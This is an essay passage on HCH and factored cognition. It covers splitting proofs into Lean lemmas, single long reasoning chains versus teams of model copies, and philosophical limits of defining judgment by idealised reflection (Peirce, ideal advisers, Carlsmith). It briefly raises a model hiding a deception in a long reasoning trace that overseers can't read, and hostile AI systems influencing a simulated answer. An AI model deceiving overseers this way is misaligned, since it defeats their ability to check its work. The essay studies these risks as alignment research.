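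For example, suppose the goal is to prove that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The system might propose two lemmas, that n³ − n is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3. Lean can confirm that these lemmas imply the goal before anyone has proved either. Separate copies can then prove the lemmas without seeing each other's work.

A division can pass this test and still be useless. Divisibility by 3 and by 4 would also imply divisibility by 6, so Lean would accept this division too. But 2³ − 2 is 6, which isn't divisible by 4, so no copy could prove the second lemma. The system would have to abandon that division and find another. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that keeps a graph of such attempts. When a lemma is too hard to prove directly, one agent adds simpler lemmas to support it, and the system marks lemmas that seem hopeless as dead ends.

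Obfuscated arguments fail under this method because Lean checks every step and doesn't accept the goal until every lemma is proved. The divisions can also be very large. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), a system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify the solutions to the sphere packing problem (how densely identical balls can fill a space) in 8 and 24 dimensions. For 8 dimensions, Gauss started from a plan prepared by people, while for 24 it worked from the original paper.

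In both cases, mathematicians had already found the proof. *Turing Agent* (2026) likewise describes agents that receive an informal proof and divide it into Lean lemmas, accepting each division only after Lean has verified it. Such systems show that models can split a known argument into thousands of pieces that separate copies can complete. This is strong evidence that an argument can be divided into easily checked steps, but weaker evidence that isolated copies could have discovered the argument, because the main idea may have come from one person or one model thinking about the whole problem.

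Programmers can check divided work by running tests, although tests rarely cover every case. The transit question has neither proofs nor tests, so a computer can't confirm that usefulness, cost and risk are the right three subquestions, or that together they settle which design is better.

### One long chain of reasoning

Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer. Such a model can try an approach, detect a problem and change direction many times, with its earlier attempts still in its context. This makes it more like Harth's solitary thinker than like a tree of copies with 15 minutes each.

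When a task fits comfortably within what one model can read and remember, such reasoning now usually matches or beats division with the same amount of compute. The results on linked facts support this, as do the small or negative gains of the strongest models. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that deal with customers and other users, and argues that anyone proposing a team should have to show that it helps. Division does better when the material is too long for one copy or when the parts are nearly independent, as in the search for pairs and the financial analysis.

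This doesn't refute the factored cognition hypothesis, which is that dividing hard tasks into parts can solve them, not that it takes the least computation. A tree that needs ten times as much computation to match one copy still matches it, and the imagined HCH tree has no limit on computation. The extra computation matters more for iterated amplification, since Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown too much.

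Most of these experiments also have the same weakness as Ought's, because a single worker could do much of the task alone. The search for pairs comes closest to avoiding this, since GPT-5 scored almost nothing by itself, but the copies could easily identify the parts of that task.

Besides improving accuracy, dividing a task can make the work easier to check. If a model recommends a transit design after writing a million words of reasoning, the city's planners can't read it all, and a mistake or a deception could be anywhere in it. They might accept a somewhat less accurate answer if other copies of the model could check each part separately. That trade is worthwhile only if the checks work, and questions like theirs have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

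## Whether a stable answer is a true or endorsed one

The city's planners might accept an answer they can't check if they believed they would reach it themselves after enough careful thought. Christiano made this kind of claim for HCH when he called it the best precise definition of enlightened judgment, though he added "for now". In another version of the text, he called HCH "a pretty problematic model" with few competitors.

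On Arbital, he had described the fixed point as a reflective equilibrium, because further reflection leaves Hugh's views unchanged. The answers are therefore stable, but they may still be false, and Hugh may reject them if he learns how the tree reached them.

The definition is also precise only once somebody has chosen the person and the time limit. Rafael Harth pointed out in the comments on Christiano's post that HCH is a family of processes, one for each combination of person and time limit. Some choices are plainly bad. Christiano imagined giving the machine to a four-year-old, whose considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction. The child would also play terrible chess, however many copies helped, yet the child's answers could be as stable as anyone's.

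Christiano hoped that adults would do far better than the child, but this assumes that adults have passed some threshold. He conceded that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults would fail too. A wiser version of those adults might look back and say that the process was fine but they weren't clever enough to carry it out. He thought the adults' considered judgment would probably still be much wiser than they were.

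### A definition, a plan and a model of computation

Some researchers treat HCH as a definition of good judgment, others as a plan for building an AI that does what a person would want, and others as a model of computation, like a Turing machine. An objection that rules out one of these uses can be irrelevant to another.

Suppose Hugh cares a lot about other people. The city asks how often the tunnel's pumps need replacing, and he replies with a cheap way to keep lead out of the drinking water, because he thinks this matters more. This counts against HCH as a definition, since the reply isn't Hugh's enlightened judgment about pumps. It is a smaller problem for the plan, because the city may welcome the advice. It doesn't affect the theorems about which problems HCH can solve, because they replace Hugh with a program that does only its assigned task.

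On Arbital, Christiano described a flaw that affects the plan but not Hugh's judgment, which stays the same however badly a machine predicts it. Suppose developers train the predictor on questions they pick at random from all possible computer files. Nearly all such files are meaningless, so the predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and still be wrong about every question anyone would ask. Christiano proposed having the predictor also learn which questions come up in practice, and training it on those.

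The definition can also be attractive when the plan is impossible to carry out. Christiano thought a system would be much more likely to act well if it chose the actions HCH would rate most highly, rather than those a person would rate most highly with the system's help. But nobody can obtain HCH's ratings, so nobody can train such a system by ordinary methods.

### Peirce's final opinion

The American philosopher Charles S. Peirce also defined a concept by the end point of a process. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), he held that the truth is the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end. His example was the speed of light. One person works it out from the passage of Venus across the sun and small shifts in the positions of stars, another from Mars and the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others from laboratory experiments. Their results may differ at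 first, but they converge as each person improves their method.

In his 1872 manuscript *Of Reality*, Peirce explained that a result is fated if it comes about however the earlier circumstances vary. HCH can fail this test. When Hugh repeats the majority of three answers, the starting accuracy determines whether the process ends in truth or error. For a given Hugh, a well-founded question has the same answer from every starting table. But the answer may change if someone else takes his place, whereas Peirce expected investigators to reach the same opinion whoever they were.

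Peirce thought that investigation could achieve this only with the help of observation. He compared the mind to a machine that can transform knowledge but can't create it unless observation supplies the facts. In the manuscript, he rejected any argument that claims to reveal a wholly new fact without new evidence. He criticized Thomas Hobbes, for example, for concluding that people act only for pleasure. Peirce thought this claim rested only on the familiar fact that people want to do what they do. His rule seems too strict for mathematics, where a long proof can reveal something nobody suspected, but it is a good warning about deep trees that reach startling conclusions about the world.

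Suppose the city has counted a bus line's passengers on ten days, and the average is likely to be off by about 400. A billion copies of Hugh can check the arithmetic, but they can't remove the error that comes from counting on only those ten days. Counting on ninety more days would reduce the likely error to about 126.

Peirce's astronomers used different observations, but all put the sun 92 or 93 million miles away. The usual explanation is that they were all measuring the same distance. Copies of Hugh may agree because they are all Hugh, rather than because their answer is true.

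HCH can take in some information from outside. In the version on Arbital, Hugh may consult a friend or run an experiment during his few days. Every copy lives through the same few days, so one could count passengers at the northern station while another counted at the southern one. But no copy could see what happened the following week, or hear from a critic who first read the work a year later.

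Peirce also allowed for stable errors. He accepted that people might all believe an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasted. The claim would still be false, because investigation would have led to a different conclusion if it had gone far enough, and some later species might complete the investigation. HCH allows no such appeal to further inquiry, because if its answer defines enlightened judgment, nothing outside the tree can show that the judgment was wrong.

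According to *Peirce on Truth as the Predestinate Opinion* (Atkins, 2018), Peirce later described truth as what people would believe if they could work out the right method of inquiry. A defender of HCH could add a similar condition, but would then have to know which method was right before setting up the tree.

### Ideal advisers

When Hugh asks what is good for him, HCH resembles the advisor in ideal-advisor theories. These theories hold that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. They use the ideal version's advice, rather than what it would want for itself, because its needs differ from yours. For example, if you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would have no wish to look it up.

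The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should idealise a person's desires if there is no independent fact for them to match. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses his comparison with a watch. Changing a weak battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a new battery would improve nothing. Similarly, if the tree's answer determined what was good for Hugh, it would be unclear why a calm Hugh with three days should count for more than a tired Hugh with three minutes.

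Sobel replied that desires deserve more authority when they respond to what an option is really like. For example, to find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester has them clear their palate between flavours. This makes sense even if the tester has no idea which flavour the person will prefer. The reply justifies having the tree collect accurate information about Hugh's options. It helps less in deciding how long each copy should think, or in what mood.

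In 1994 Sobel raised four objections to ideal-advisor theories, which are summarised in a forum post co-written by crazy88. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there are many ideal versions of them, who may give conflicting advice. HCH seems to avoid this by copying Hugh at a single moment, but somebody has to choose that moment.

Two of the objections concern experience. Sobel argued that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can keep them from judging another fairly. An ideal adviser might therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But an adviser with all these memories might no longer see each life as it had seemed at the time, or might go mad.

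The copies in HCH resemble people with amnesia, since each starts without the others' memories. Nobody recovers the memories later, so both of these dangers disappear. But the root receives only written reports, which can't replace the experience if Sobel is right. A copy that has only a few days also lacks the time to live another life.

The remaining objection is that an adviser accustomed to perfection might conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead, much as someone with a severe brain injury might undervalue their present life by comparing it with their old one. This objection applies less to HCH, because the root is the ordinary Hugh.

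The post also distinguishes between defining what is good for someone and finding it out. A definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, but a method for finding it out only has to be accurate enough. The post applies this distinction to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should be guided by what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. HCH also does better as a source of advice than as a definition, but Christiano's claim about specifying judgment precisely is open to the stricter test for definitions.

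In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that different ways of idealising the same person may lead to different values, with no neutral way to choose between them. In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist who read it would think it had revealed a better way to live, while one who had only heard about it might call it brainwashing. If an idealised Hugh has read everything, he has read this novel too, and the order in which he read his books may also have affected his values.

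The ideal version's approval of the process that produced it is weak evidence that the process was good. If someone brainwashed Hugh into caring only about paperclips, he would approve of the brainwashing, because it led him to make more paperclips. For the same reason, asking HCH whether to trust HCH is a weak test.

Carlsmith also found no natural place to stop improving the process. If ten copies spend a thousand years checking each step, a hundred could spend longer, and others could check their work. The few days that Christiano gives Hugh are just as arbitrary a limit.

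Carlsmith still thinks idealising can be useful. If nearly all plausible ideal versions of a person agree on something, such as not wanting to spend their life eating bricks, their verdict deserves respect. Where they disagree, he argues, the person has to choose, and the choice partly creates their values. On this view, Hugh can treat the tree's answer as one piece of advice among several.

### What could correct a wrong answer

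How much Hugh should trust a stable answer depends on what could expose it if it were wrong. In mathematics, a simple check may be enough. Suppose Hugh firmly believes that 91 is prime. His copies would all vote that it is. But if he asks separate copies to divide 91 by each number from 2 to 9, the copy given 7 will report that 7 × 13 = 91. Hugh or anyone else can confirm this with a calculator, whatever they believed before.

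A proof checker verifies only the formal statement it is given. Suppose Hugh wants to prove that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, and a copy writes a formal definition that wrongly counts 1 as a prime. The statement is then trivial, because 1 divides every number, and the checker will accept a proof of it.

Checking also doesn't produce ideas like Ramanujan's. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* notes that researchers were still discovering in 2011 and 2012 that passing comments in his writings were deep results in number theory.

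Factual questions need observations. Christiano's example on Arbital was "Exactly how much does Mars weigh?" Hugh can get a good answer from existing measurements. One copy looks up the distance from the centre of Mars to its moon Phobos, a = 9.376 × 10⁶ metres. Another looks up the time that Phobos takes to go round, T = 27,550 seconds, and a third looks up the gravitational constant, G = 6.674 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units. The root then calculates the mass:

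M = 4π²a³ / (GT²) ≈ 6.4 × 10²³ kilograms.

Physicists know G only to about one part in 45,000, so more thought can't make this calculation more accurate than that. If every source available to Hugh gave a value of G that was 1% too high, every copy would agree on a mass about 1% too low. In 1876, the tree couldn't have used this method, because nobody had yet seen the moons of Mars.

Christiano doubted that this was a serious drawback, because if Hugh is asked what to do and lacks a fact, the right answer may be to run an experiment. He also expected considered judgment to use any available evidence extremely efficiently.

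A wrong answer about Hugh's own values is harder to identify, because only Hugh can correct it. Suppose he is deciding whether to devote the next ten years to research, family or travel. The post by crazy88 and a co-author suggests resolving conflicts between ideal versions of a person through a parliament in which the versions vote and make trades. Hugh's parliament might have three members, each of whom began their long reflection as Hugh at a different age.

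| Hugh's age at the start | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Travel | Research | Family |
| 45 | Research | Family | Travel |
| 65 | Family | Travel | Research |

Travel beats research by two votes to one, research beats family, and family beats travel. If the members vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so the order of voting decides how Hugh should spend ten years. Trading votes might resolve the cycle, but the result would then depend on the rules for trading. Hugh can also try one of these lives for a year and change his mind, but a copy with only a few days can't do that for him.

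### Philosophical luck

Many philosophical questions have no agreed test, and Hugh can't settle them by deciding what he prefers. Suppose he asks whether he would survive if a machine destroyed his body and built an exact replica elsewhere. If he happens to think of himself as a set of memories and plans, he asks whether the replica would have them. The copies say yes, and he concludes that he would survive. If he thinks of himself as a living body, he asks whether that body would still exist. The copies say no, and he concludes that he would not survive. The copies answer correctly in both cases, but Hugh's conclusion depends on how he thought of himself when he started.

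HCH may therefore be subject to philosophical luck. If Hugh starts in an unproductive frame of mind, every new copy starts in it too, and it also affects how he interprets their replies. If he asks for objections, one copy might point out that the machine could build two new people, who can't both be him. But he would judge how serious that objection is with help from copies who share his inclinations. If he searches more widely for anything that might change his mind, he risks finding the most persuasive attractors, whether or not they are true.

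Someone could measure part of this luck by starting the tree from Hugh's state on 100 different mornings. If 70 trees returned the answer that he would survive and 30 that he would not, the answer would depend on the morning. Even if all 100 trees returned the same answer, it might still depend on using Hugh rather than someone else.

Defenders of HCH can reply that human research runs the same risk. A reliable imitation of people, given much more thinking time, should be able to find any right answer they could find by themselves. If the imitation would end in a bad attractor, their own research would too, so avoiding HCH wouldn't help.

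This reply is convincing for mistakes that everyone would make. Suppose that 5% of philosophical questions fall in a blind spot everyone shares, and that on each of the others, each person has an independent 25% chance of starting in a hopeless frame of mind. A tree of Hughs then fails on about 29% of the questions, however large it is. A community of ten people, in which one good start is enough, fails on about 5%. The community would therefore fail on only about one in six of the questions that the tree gets wrong. These figures overstate the community's advantage, because a lone dissenter doesn't always persuade the others, and people with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

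Putting all ten people in Hugh's place would remove most of this difference, but it would make the imitation harder because the model would have to predict how they change each other's minds. Including the whole world would bring in more critics, but an accurate prediction of the world might include hostile AI systems that could influence the answers.

Longer turns would give each copy time to learn the earlier work, though not the intuitions that nobody had managed to write down.

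A research community also keeps finding new kinds of evidence. Peirce mentions that people first inferred the earth's rotation from the movements of the stars, and later found a new proof using a long pendulum whose direction of swing slowly turned. A copy of Hugh with a few days and a high ceiling could have done the pendulum experiment, but only if he had thought of it. In philosophy, where few experiments are decisive, the community's main advantage may be its newcomers. They have learned the subject in different ways and have no old positions to defend, whereas every new copy of Hugh has Hugh's education and opinions.

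The reply also assumes that the imitation will have enough time. If developers wait until they can build a reliable one, they may have little time left to use it, and research that started earlier might have achieved more.

A community can also reverse its conclusions after acting on them. Coherent extrapolated volition, as the post by crazy88 and a co-author describes it, was meant to extrapolate people's wishes once and then act on the result. If people used HCH this way, a bad answer could do lasting damage before anyone found the mistake. They could instead use it for small steps that leave them safer and better able to think, and keep the power to reject the next step. They would then have a chance to compare each answer with its consequences, and could stop following the tree once they no longer agreed with it.
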